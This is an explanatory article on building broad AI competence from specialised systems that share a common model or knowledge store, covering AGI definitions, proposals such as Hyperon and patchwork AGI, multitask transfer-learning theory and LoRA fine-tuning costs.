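# Narrow AGI on a common base: how specialised AI systems share knowledge, and what transfers between them

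## What is proposed, and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for a machine that could learn and do most of what people do with their minds. The best-funded approach is to train ever larger general-purpose models, each on as much human writing as its developer can gather. Several groups of researchers propose or expect a different route, in which broad competence comes from many specialised systems, perhaps one for medicine and another for law, that draw to differing degrees on a common base. This base may be a trained model from which they all descend, or a store of knowledge that they all read from and write to. The hope is that each specialist then costs less to build than it would alone, and that the collection becomes more capable as it grows.

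### Models, weights and specialists

In AI, a model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, images or measurements as numbers and produces other numbers, which software turns back into words or pictures. Its weights determine what it computes. These are adjustable numbers, and even a small language model has several billion of them. To set the weights, a training procedure gives a language model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word). The procedure compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable. After trillions of words, the weights hold a good deal of grammar, fact and habits of argument, spread so widely that no single weight holds any one fact.

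A model turns an input such as "the patient denies chest pain" into long lists of numbers, its internal features, and computes its answer from them. These lists are the model's representation of the sentence. A useful representation puts "denies chest pain" close to "reports no chest pain" and far from "has chest pain", although all three are worded almost the same. Representations matter here because tasks that look unrelated can use the same ones.

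Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of data or tasks. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of a language model on clinical notes and treatment guidelines, and another copy on contracts and court judgments. The results are a medical specialist and a legal specialist, where a specialist is any system trained or equipped for one domain. Both inherit basics such as how "unless" works and that 2019 came before 2021 from the common model, the single trained network they were copied from. They might also use the same database of approved drugs, which would be a shared store, meaning knowledge kept outside any model's weights. A "common base" can be a common model, a shared store, or both.

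The question of whether a hospital is liable for a missed drug interaction needs both a medical and a legal specialist. The router, the component that decides which specialist handles a request, has to send the question to both, and the system has to combine their answers.

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. If training the common model on contracts helps it handle dosing instructions, because both are full of nested exceptions, the transfer is positive. If the model starts to read "discharge" as the end of a contract when a doctor means the end of a hospital stay, the transfer is negative. Once the developer has separated the two copies, neither benefits from what the other learns unless someone combines them again or writes the lesson into a store that both consult.

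### Narrow AI, AGI and the ground between

Ben Goertzel popularised the term AGI in a 2007 book at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. Goertzel calls the term imprecise and informal. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, he applies it to computer systems that do things we consider intelligent when people do them, including things nobody specifically programmed or trained the systems to do. Narrow AI, by contrast, does highly specific things that it was programmed or trained to do. IBM's article gives the models behind self-driving cars as an example of intelligence confined to one domain.

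Definitions of AGI have multiplied since. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort them by whether a system must do its tasks straight away or only be able to learn them. They also sort them by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important part of what humans can do. The resulting targets are quite different. One well-known definition requires the versatility of a well-educated adult, which a single specialist probably could not approach. OpenAI's charter refers to highly autonomous systems, in the plural, that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A large enough set of specialists could meet that description without any one of them being general.

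*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) offers a formal way to ask whether such a set counts as AGI. The paper sets conditions for AGI, all relative to a stated distribution of tasks, meaning a range of possible tasks with a probability attached to each. The breadth condition requires an agent to reach a threshold score on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowance for failure. With a threshold of 80 per cent and δ = 0.05, the agent must score 80 per cent or better on at least 95 draws in 100, on average. The adaptivity condition allows a limited amount of practice within the task before the score counts. The transfer condition requires the agent's expected score on new tasks to rise after it has worked through some number of tasks from the distribution.

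The transfer condition is meant to exclude a "bag of independent skills". A thousand specialists behind a good router might seem broad but still fail this condition, because the other 999 would not make the thousandth any better. A common base has to provide that improvement if it is to do anything a router cannot.

The phrase "narrow AGI" has no settled meaning. It is most useful as a name for a system meant to learn and reason flexibly within one domain. A program that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays is narrow AI. A medical narrow AGI could take up a disease absent from its training, read the literature on it, propose a mechanism and work out which test would separate two explanations, but it could not draft a lease. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase without defining it, in a quotation from co-author Alexey Potapov. He suggests treating deep neural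 networks, including large language models, as specialised modules comparable to reflexes or skills. On that view, they are a broad kind of narrow AI and fall short even of narrow AGI.

An old objection holds that narrow AI can't lead to general AI. Towards Data Science's *No, you can't get from Narrow AI to AGI* argues that the designer of a narrow AI uses their own intelligence to solve one well-defined problem, by whatever trick works, so the finished program doesn't need the learning, memory or reasoning that general intelligence requires. The essay accepts that AGI-like designs can lead to narrow applications. Its argument is a good one about chess programs, but it is much weaker against a specialist model fine-tuned from a broad language model, because the developer starts with the broad system and narrows it.

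### What each proposal would share

K. Eric Drexler gave an earlier statement of the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), under the name Comprehensive AI Services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument as follows: superintelligent capabilities are more likely to arise from coordinating modular services, each bounded to a task, than from one monolithic agent. The idea has older roots in cognitive science. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) traces its version to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, which pictured intelligence as the joint effort of many small agents. This earlier work leaves open what the parts should have in common, and the recent proposals differ a great deal on that question.

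Hyperon, the programme that Goertzel leads, puts the most into the common base. It is an open-source rewrite of an older system called OpenCog. Its centre is the Atomspace, a shared store that holds facts, goals and programs together as one network of linked items. The parts around the store work in quite different ways: logical reasoning, an evolutionary search for useful programs, a process that shifts attention from one region of the store to another, and neural networks, which the designers call lobes. Much of the coordination between these parts happens through the store, because each part takes its knowledge from there and puts its results back. The designers also count on what they call cognitive synergy, which means that when one method gets stuck, the system translates the problem into a form suited to another kind of memory, and another way of learning takes over.

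The applications that Goertzel and colleagues had in view in 2023 included an assistant that plays Minecraft, a rewritable memory for the language models behind humanoid robots, symbolic control of image generators and an estimate of a person's biological age. One project directly involves carrying knowledge across domains. A sister company has analysed the DNA of fruit flies that live five to eight times as long as ordinary ones, and its researchers want to know which causes of that longevity would hold in humans. The group's largest claim is that a large-scale Hyperon system could plausibly reach human-level general intelligence if it learned by interacting with people across a suitable range of application areas. They acknowledge that the software of the time lacked many abilities of an ordinary one-year-old child. SecurityBrief Asia reported that a release for outside developers followed,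 with an improved Atomspace.

For the claim to come true, the applications would have to write to the same store; running the same software would not be enough. Something the Minecraft player writes there would also have to be useful to the program that studies flies. A common format lets that program read the lesson but does not ensure that the lesson is useful.

The Princeton group around Belova would share far less. It argues that large general models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, which already had exact formal languages, and generalise poorly where no such structure exists. The group therefore proposes first building an explicit abstraction for each domain, such as an ontology of legal concepts or a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. Software then generates training problems from this abstraction. If a medical graph records that drug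 A blocks a certain enzyme and that the same enzyme breaks down drug B, software can follow the two links to produce a question about a patient who takes both drugs, along with a chain of reasoning that a computer can check. Training on many such problems is meant to turn a small language model, of perhaps 3 to 32 billion weights, into a "domain-specific superintelligence", a model that is superhuman in one field.

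A society of these models works behind an orchestrator, a lightweight general-purpose language model that acts as router and editor. To evaluate a new medicine, for example, the orchestrator splits the question and sends one part to a biochemistry specialist and another to a legal one, and the specialists reconcile their findings. Belova and colleagues claim that an organisation can swap in an updated specialist without retraining the rest. They also claim that the energy per answer should fall by orders of magnitude, because only the relevant specialists run for each question, and that some specialists could run on a phone. As the library of specialists grows and the orchestrator improves, they argue, the society would approach the breadth of AGI "asymptotically", making a single giant model unnecessary.

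The specialists in this design do not need to share any weights. They are connected by an agreed set of concepts, and the group says these shared abstractions provide the "common interfaces" between models. An interface lets the biochemistry model pass its result to the legal model, but it does not help the legal model learn law from fewer examples. Most of the promised gain therefore comes from division of labour, and only a little from transfer. The design also relies heavily on the orchestrator, which needs enough knowledge of every field to detect when a question involves it. If the orchestrator misses the legal side of the new medicine, the legal specialist never receives the question.

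Goldfeder, Wyder and their co-authors, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, propose a goal and a way to measure progress more than a design. They would replace AGI as the goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. The shared part would be generic knowledge gained through self-supervised learning, in which the system predicts parts of its data from other parts, so nobody has to label the data. They add a world model, an internal simulation of how situations unfold, for planning. Specialised modules of different kinds would build on this shared base. They want engineers to design the coordination between modules deliberately, but don't prescribe a particular coordinator.

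Their case for specialising rests on finite resources and on the "no free lunch" theorems about learning algorithms. They expect a machine that has to both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry to do worse at each task than a specialist, unless it specialises internally.

Measuring speed of adaptation avoids an endless checklist of skills, but somebody still has to choose which tasks to time. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the goal to tasks with "utility" and leave others to define utility. The measure also depends on what a system already knows. A system that masters tax law in a day because its base had already absorbed the tax code has not obviously adapted faster than one that took a week and began with no law at all. François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues name as the closest to their own, accounts for this by measuring how efficiently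 a system learns relative to its prior knowledge and experience. Any claim that a common base makes new specialists quick to train needs the same correction, because otherwise it ignores the resources used to build the base.

Patchwork AGI is a forecast that could come true without anyone intending it. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents (programs built around models that use tools and act over many steps), with no single agent being general. They illustrate this with a financial report that no agent in the network could produce alone. One agent takes the request and delegates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth writes and runs code to find trends, and the first agent assembles the result.

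The common base may be only a communication standard, such as the Model Context Protocol or Agent2Agent, which lets agents find one another and pass work along. The agents may also share much more, since they can be copies of one model. Their skills, tools and surrounding software stay separate. An orchestrator could coordinate the agents, or they could buy one another's services in a market or work together directly without a central coordinator. The driving force is price, because a frontier model costs too much for most jobs. Businesses therefore use cheaper models that are good enough, and a supply of fine-tuned specialists grows to meet that demand.

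That economy benefits buyers, but it also worries the authors. A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, and no single developer would be in a position to test it before release. Adding a better orchestrator to an existing network could bring it about suddenly. The authors suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive domains.

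The forecast assumes that most models can complete only software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. That premise has dated quickly, and by late 2026 the strongest models often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single models gain the skills they lacked, the forecast depends less on those gaps and more on specialised systems staying cheaper.

### Common standards or variety

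Belova and colleagues want abstractions that many models share and parts that fit together. Tomašev and colleagues think that communication standards may matter as much for general capability as the skills of the agents they connect. By contrast, Goldfeder and colleagues write that "Homogeneity kills research." They are criticising the dominance of autoregressive language models, which produce text one fragment at a time, each conditioned on those before it. Shared tools and benchmarks make it convenient for everyone to work on the same design. The field may then settle on a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, although a very different one would do better.

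They cite LeCun's argument about compounding error to show that the dominant design has such limits. If each step of an answer goes wrong with probability *e*, the whole answer of *n* steps is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of one per cent, the chance of a right answer is 37 per cent for a hundred steps and less than one per cent for five hundred. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that a wrong step can never be corrected. The formula does not apply to a model that runs its own code and repairs it when it fails, and it plainly does not apply to models that work through a day's worth of programming. The general case for variety does not depend on this example.

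The two camps would still disagree in practice, although a message standard lets builders put any kind of system behind it and so could in principle satisfy both. Every specialist in the Princeton society is a small language model, so the systems behind its interfaces would have the uniformity that Goldfeder and colleagues object to. An interface also favours components that can use it easily. A world model predicts the motion of a robot arm in its own internal features, and that prediction has to be converted into words or graph links before an orchestrator built on a language model can use it. The conversion loses detail. Hyperon has a similar problem, because it allows many different methods but requires them all to exchange knowledge through the Atomspace.

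### Are people general?

The argument over targets rests partly on a disagreement about whether humans are general intelligences. If they are, AGI has at least one existing example. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that they are not. In their view, evolution equipped humans for a limited set of tasks that mattered to survival, and we mistake that set for everything because we cannot perceive what lies outside it. Their main example is chess, which they say humans play badly. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but an ordinary modern computer plays far better, and the program is not especially hard to write.

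Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk answered an earlier form of this argument on social media in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two accuse them of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every computable environment, and nobody says that humans do. On Hassabis and Musk's view, the brain is "extremely general" in the sense of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, in that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

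Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans can do neither. They do not take it as obvious that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but even if it is, finite memory, time and attention limit people to a small fraction of possible problems.

The disagreement is over whether a system can be called general with the qualifier "given enough time, memory and data". If it can, generality describes the kind of machine the brain is; if not, it describes human performance, which everyone agrees has limits. The stricter standard, without the qualifier, excludes every physical system. Writing down an arbitrary rule over a hundred yes-or-no inputs takes a table of about 10³⁰ answers, more than any brain or data centre can hold. Since no possible machine could meet this standard, it is a poor way to distinguish people from machines, or one machine from another.

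Chess also offers evidence for both views. The best human players fall far short of what is possible, yet a brain that evolved for other purposes can learn an invented game to a very high standard. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that humans have an incredible ability to adapt and specialise within the range of tasks for which they evolved. A doctor and a lawyer start with much the same kind of brain and develop different expertise. One side calls this common equipment general and the other calls it specialised but adaptable, but the choice of word matters very little to someone deciding whether to build specialists on a common base.

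### Four claims open to test

What does matter is a smaller set of claims about learning and engineering. No proposal relies on all of them equally.

1. Tasks learned together need less data than the same tasks learned apart.
2. Once a common base exists, a specialist is cheap to make from it.
3. Developers can update one part without retraining the others or making them worse.
4. The breadth of the whole grows as specialists join.

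Hyperon relies more than the other proposals on learning that transfers between applications. Goldfeder and colleagues caution that learning one task can improve performance on another when the two share an underlying structure, but can harm it when they compete for the same capacity inside a model. The patchwork forecast depends mainly on specialists being cheap. The main practical advantage of the Princeton design is that its parts can be updated separately.

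The claims about joint learning and separate updating are in tension. Two specialist systems with no weights in common are easy to replace separately, but neither learns anything from the other. If they run on the same weights, they may well learn from each other, but a change made for lawyers can also alter the output doctors get. A developer who wants both advantages has to find something the systems can share that lets each benefit from what the other learns without being harmed by the other's updates.

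Growing breadth can mean simply that a society covers more subjects. A society that gains its first tax specialist can now answer tax questions, which is true but not very interesting. The stronger claim is that the new specialist also makes possible work that no member could do alone, or that it was easier to train because the others came before it. The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of specialists. Ten specialists form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and in each pair the two fields may use the same word for different things.

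## Why tasks learned together can need less data

The idea that tasks need less data when learned together rests on a simple mathematical model, which makes each prediction with two functions. A representation *h*, shared by all tasks, turns the input *x* into a short list of features. Each task *t* then has its own head, a small function *f*ₜ that turns those features into an answer, so the prediction is *f*ₜ(*h*(*x*)). In a neural network, *h* might be every layer but the last, and *f*ₜ a weighted sum of the features. Most of the numbers to learn are then in *h*, and every task's data helps to set them.

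### Nine outputs from one hidden layer

In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) tested this arrangement on small neural networks. Some learned only to steer a simulated car from a single row of 32 pixels, while another also learned to report eight facts about the road, such as the position of its left edge and the number of lanes. Its nine outputs shared one hidden layer, the middle layer where a network computes its features. Every network trained on the same images. The nine-output network's steering error was 16 per cent lower than that of the best steering-only network and 28 per cent lower than the average for the steering-only networks.

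Extra outputs add noise to training, and noise sometimes helps a network by itself. To test whether this explained the advantage, Caruana shuffled the eight extra labels at random among the images, which kept their overall distribution but broke their connection to the road in each picture. The advantage disappeared, so noise alone did not explain it.

Caruana calls one cause of the gain "data amplification". If the steering angle and the position of the left edge both depend on where the road's centre is, and each label has its own independent noise, then each image provides two noisy measurements of the same hidden quantity. Together they give a more accurate estimate of it than either does alone. Another cause is "eavesdropping". A feature may be hard to learn from one task but easy to learn from another, and once training on the second task has put it in the hidden layer, the network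 can use it for the first.

The extra labels are needed only during training. In a database of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 35 lab results came back only after admission, too late to help decide whom to admit. Caruana trained a network to predict these results as well as each patient's risk. Among the patients it ranked as low-risk, the death rate was 6 to 12 per cent lower than among those ranked low-risk by a network trained on risk alone, although the difference was statistically significant at only three of the five cut-offs.

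### A thousand inputs and ten shared directions

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out how much data such sharing could save. His tasks come from an "environment", a probability distribution over related tasks. Telling one handwritten character from all the others is one task, and the environment contains such a task for every character. For features computed by a neural network, he proved that the number of examples needed per task grows no faster than

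*k* + *W*/*T*

where *k* is the number of features, *W* is the number of weights in the shared representation and *T* is the number of tasks. The formula leaves out constants and the dependence on how accurate the result must be. Each task pays for its own head, and all of them split the cost of the base.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks, each of which is to predict a number from a weighted sum of the same 1,000 measurements. If the developer trains a separate model for each task, each model has 1,000 weights to fit, which makes 100,000 in all.

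Now suppose that all 100 lists of weights are mixtures of the same ten lists, each of which is a direction in the space of measurements. In medicine, one direction might combine several blood values into something like kidney function. The representation computes the ten combinations, which takes 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 weights. Each head uses ten weights to mix the results, so the 100 heads add another 1,000. The total is 11,000 weights, or 110 per task, which matches Baxter's formula (10 + 10,000/100). A new task that mixes the same ten directions needs only the ten weights of its own head.

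The saving depends heavily on the number of tasks. With ten tasks, sharing takes 1,010 weights per task, slightly more than learning them separately. With a thousand tasks it takes 20, and with ten thousand it takes 11. So the data needed per task falls steeply at first and then hardly at all. On this model, a growing collection of specialists would get most of the reduction in data per task early.

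The number of weights is only a rough guide to the number of examples needed, because noisy data requires several examples per weight. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) gives the relation for linear regression. With *m* examples of a new task, the excess error (the error beyond what the best possible predictor would make) is of order *k*/*m*, plus a term for any error in the base. Without a base, it is of order *d*/*m*, where *d* is the number of inputs. If the noise has variance 1 and the developer wants an excess error of 0.1, the new task needs about 100 examples with a perfect base and about 10,000 without one.

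### What the error bounds promise

No real base is perfect, so a guarantee for a new task has to cover errors in the base as well as in the head. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, proved one for a two-stage procedure. The learner first fits the representation and the heads together on *T* training tasks with *n* examples each. It then freezes the representation and fits a new head on *m* examples of the new task. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error on the new task is at most

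(1/*ν*) · √[(*C*(*H*) + *T*·*C*(*F*)) / (*nT*)] + √[*C*(*F*) / *m*]

Here *H* is the set of representations the learner may choose from, and *F* is the set of heads. *C* measures the complexity of a set, which in simple cases is roughly the number of adjustable weights. *ν* (nu) measures how diverse the training tasks are, and a low value weakens the guarantee.

In the example, *C*(*H*) is 10,000 and *C*(*F*) is 10, so the fraction under the first root is 11,000/(100*n*), or 110/*n*. This first term comes from imperfections in the base. It shrinks as the training tasks supply more data, and since *nT* is their total number of examples, data from every task helps in learning the representation. The second term comes from learning the head and depends only on the new task's own data, so a million more contracts would not reduce it for a medical task.

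An earlier result is less generous about new tasks. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2016), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, bounded the average excess error on the training tasks themselves by an expression of the form

*a*/√(*nT*) + *b*/√*n* + √[8 ln(4/*δ*) / (*nT*)]

where *a* reflects the richness of the set of representations, *b* reflects the heads and the size of the features, and *δ* is the probability that the guarantee fails. For a new task drawn from the same environment, the first term typically falls only as 1/√*T*. More data on the old tasks no longer improves it; only more tasks do.

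In an extreme case, every task in an environment consists of one example repeated for ever. More copies of that example teach the learner nothing new, so it can learn more about the environment only by seeing more tasks. Tripuraneni and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution and that the training tasks cover whatever the new task will need. A developer who can't vouch for that coverage is closer to the situation that Maurer and colleagues describe, where a hundred specialists still count as only a hundred observations of what specialists are like, however much data each one has.

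These are worst-case guarantees, and they can require far more data than the count of weights suggests. In one classification setting, Maurer and colleagues call it safe to have many more than *k*²*d* tasks, where *k*²*d* is 100,000 in the example. They also find that sharing helps little if the 1,000 measurements really vary in only about ten ways, because each task is then already easy to learn alone.

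The theorem that Tripuraneni and colleagues prove for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, has a different limitation. It requires *n* to exceed a constant times *d*, so every training task needs at least on the order of 1,000 examples, roughly the number at which learning that task alone becomes feasible. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a new task needs few examples, but not the claim that about 110 examples are enough for each of the original hundred tasks.

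### Directions the base lacks

Suppose a new task depends partly on an eleventh direction, at right angles to the ten in the base. Its true weights put 0.8 on a direction the base has and 0.6 on the missing one. If the inputs are independent and equally variable, the missing direction accounts for 0.6² = 36 per cent of the variation that the model should predict. No head can recover it, because a head can only mix the ten numbers it receives, so this error remains however many examples the head is trained on. With a few thousand examples, a developer could well get a better model by training from scratch.

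The base can also lack directions that matter in the field because the training tasks were too alike. Suppose that ten directions matter, but all 100 training tasks mix the same three. The learner has room for ten directions but evidence for only three, so it fits the other seven to noise. Its errors on the training tasks may be tiny, but it will still fail on a new task that needs any of the other seven, and more data on the same 100 tasks won't help.

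The diversity *ν* measures how well the training tasks guard against this danger. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare the learned representation with the true one, letting every task refit its head. They measure the average accuracy lost on the training tasks and the accuracy lost on the worst possible new task. The training tasks have diversity *ν* if the worst-case loss is at most 1/*ν* times the average loss, plus a small allowance. In the linear example, *ν* depends on how strongly the training heads use the least-used direction. If the heads have length 1 and spread evenly over ten directions, this strength is 1/10. If they use only three of the ten, it is zero, and the guarantee no longer holds.

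Cai and colleagues worked out how much a weak direction increases the error in the learned base. When each task has enough data, the squared error is of order *d*/(*λnT*), where *λ* is the strength of the weakest direction. For 100 tasks spread evenly over ten directions, this is 1,000/(0.1 × 100*n*), or 100/*n*, so all the tasks contribute to the data needed to learn the base, as the simple count suggests.

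If 99 tasks point in one direction and one points in another, the rare direction has strength 1/100 and the error becomes 1,000/*n*. The odd task would have reached the same rate alone, so the other 99 did not help it. This still improves on the best earlier guarantee, which would have given 100,000/*n*. Similarly, a hundred legal specialists and one medical specialist make a poor base for a second medical specialist, even if the total amount of data is large.

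The method behind the linear result fits each task separately, stacks the fitted weights into a table with one row per task, and extracts the directions that best account for the table. The fitted weights contain noise, and when the inputs vary unevenly, that noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. The extracted directions may then reflect noise instead of shared structure, and adding tasks does not fix this. Cai and colleagues first rescale the table so that the noise is equally strong in every direction. Because their method also starts with separate fits, it too needs at least *d* examples per task for linear regression. Their result for yes-or-no classification requires only on the order of *k* examples per task, but it assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve and vary equally in every direction.

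### Where large networks depart from the theory

Almost every assumption in this theory fails for a large language model. Clinical notes and contracts do not come from one distribution of inputs. Nobody knows whether they share a single true representation, or how many directions it would have. Training finds a good set of weights, but not necessarily the best one. Developers often change the base later, whereas the two-stage procedure keeps it frozen. Recent work relaxes some of these assumptions, usually one or two at a time and in models small enough to analyse.

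Even in the linear case, the best shared base is hard to find with standard optimisers because the model multiplies the base by the heads. The older bounds assume a perfect optimiser. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) replaces it with a practical algorithm, but only for linear bases.

Large networks also have far more weights than most tasks have examples, so a bound based only on the number of weights is useless. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) confines each task's weights to a small number of shared directions in the space of all weights. For a new task, the method adds some random directions in case the shared ones are too few. On every dataset tested, the method gave tighter bounds than training from scratch.

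Specialists rarely all arrive at once, and *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, 2025) studies tasks that come one after another. Its algorithm draws a small sample of each new task and fits only a head on the existing base. If the error is close enough to the best achievable, the algorithm keeps the base as it is. Otherwise it collects more data, stores it, and refits the base on all the tasks that have failed this test. The maximum number of refits depends on the task-eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest run of tasks that can each still reveal something new about the representation. In a noiseless version of the linear example, this dimension would be about ten, because each task that fails the test reveals another direction.

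This is an appealing recipe for a growing collection of specialists, but the test requires the learner to know in advance how noisy each task is, or at least to have an upper limit on the noise. Otherwise, a high error might mean either a bad base or an unpredictable task. Wang and colleagues prove that in linear regression, telling the two apart can take a number of examples that grows with √*d*, which reduces the saving when a head needs only ten examples.

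Language models can also learn a task without a new head or any change to their weights, by inferring it from examples in the prompt. This is called in-context learning, and the diversity of training tasks matters here too. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) confirms that a simplified model can work out new tasks only if its training tasks are diverse enough, with a sharp threshold below which it memorises the training tasks instead.

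*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies how far apart the tasks are. Each task is a direction, and the training tasks fill a cap on a sphere around one pole. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, handled tasks near the opposite pole only once the cap reached about 120 degrees from its centre. The tasks in a much narrower cap already vary along every dimension, so in the linear theory that cap would be sufficient with enough data. It wasn't sufficient for these transformers, which suggests that real training can require more variety than the formal condition does.

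Training on varied tasks may also speed up learning. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how a model first learns what its tasks have in common and then learns their differences much faster. The paper proves this for a model simple enough to analyse mathematically and finds the same pattern in experiments with GPT-2, an early language model.

For anyone making specialists, the most important assumption is that the base is frozen, because fine-tuning the base can add a direction that no head can. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a small network that already has all but one of the features it needs. It shows that the network can learn the missing feature from a number of examples proportional to *d*, the number of inputs, however many features it already has.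 Learning everything from scratch would take at least on the order of *d* times the number of features. With 1,000 inputs and ten known features, that is roughly 1,000 examples with the base and 11,000 without it, ignoring constants. Learning the new direction still takes about a hundred times as many examples as learning a new head.

The result depends on a fine-tuning procedure in which the head adapts much faster than the layer beneath it. A spare unit with very small weights can then turn quickly towards the missing feature while the established units barely move. The proof covers a single new feature at right angles to the known ones, and requires the number of inputs to be large compared with the square of the number of known features.

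Boursier and Flammarion also ran an experiment with 20 known features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples, this time without the right angles. Training only the head could not remove all of the error. Ordinary fine-tuning, with every layer learning at the same rate, fitted the training data almost perfectly but damaged the old features and did worse on new data. The two-speed method kept the old features nearly intact and learned the new one, though it needed many more passes through the data.

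Changing the base a little also helps in other simplified models. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026) finds that adding a small trainable correction to frozen weights consistently beats leaving the base alone. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) finds that earlier training helps most when the new task has little data, as expected from the older bounds.

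However, training the base more does not always help with later tasks. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) analyses the same kind of small correction and finds that, for several common types of network unit, a more strongly trained base can start a new task with a lower error but take longer to adapt to it.

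## How a specialist is made from a common model

To make a specialist, a developer chooses which weights to train and what feedback to use. The feedback can be worked examples, such as customers' questions paired with good replies. Training on these works the same way as training on general text. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a score for the model's own answers. Either kind of feedback can change all the weights or only a small set of added ones.

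### Changing every weight

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each specialist is a complete new model. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so ten specialists made from it take up about 160 GB.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. For each weight, the computer also has to store a gradient, which gives the direction of the next adjustment, and usually two running averages of past gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory needed to train a 70-billion-weight model at 560 GB or more, on at least eight of Nvidia's A100 processors. That is four two-byte numbers per weight. Many developers store some of these numbers at higher precision, which takes more memory.

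### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the common model and trains a small addition to its matrices, the tables of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. If *W*₀ is an original matrix, the specialist uses

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

Suppose *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the developer sets the adapter's rank to 16. Then *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they hold 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.8 per cent of the 16,777,216 numbers in *W*₀.

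The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*₀ but is much more constrained. *A* reduces the 4,096 input features to 16 combinations, and *B* maps those 16 to the 4,096 output features. The adapter can therefore respond to only 16 directions in its input, while *W*₀ still processes the whole input as before. *B* is initially zero, so the specialist is identical to the common model when training begins.

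*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) reports that a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 43.6 million weights. The adapter takes about 87 MB to store, compared with 16 GB for a full copy of the model. A server can also load the common model once and keep many adapters in memory beside it (Thinking Machines, *LoRA Without Regret*, 2025). Training an adapter also takes less memory than training the full model. For the 70-billion-weight model in the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, it takes 145 GB, most of it for the frozen weights.

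LoRA reduces computation by much less. Full training passes each input through a matrix, passes the error back through it, and calculates how to adjust the matrix. For a matrix with *N* rows and columns, each step takes *N*² multiplications. LoRA still needs the first two steps, because the frozen weights are used in every answer, and saves only on the third. The total drops from 3*N*² to 2*N*² + 6*Nr*, where *r* is the rank. In the example, that is 67 per cent of the multiplications in full training.

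LoRA may also need more training steps, which offsets some of the computation it saves. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a small model trained with LoRA reached the same skill as with full training using 5 to 15% less computation, but took 13 to 56% more steps. Each figure comes from a single run.

### When a small adapter is enough

Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models with adapters of rank 1 to 512, and tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) separately for each. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning. On larger sets, low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind. LoRA also did worse when each adjustment averaged over many examples, and when the adapters covered only the attention layers, which carry information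 between words.

The lab attributes the limit to capacity. It cites earlier work showing that a network can store about two bits per weight, and estimates that memorising text takes about one bit per token (a word or fragment of a word). At those rates, the Qwen adapter, with its 43.6 million weights, could memorise roughly 87 million tokens. This is only a rough guide, because a specialist seldom needs to memorise its training text. Still, an adapter of that size looks ample for a few thousand support conversations and small for a medical library.

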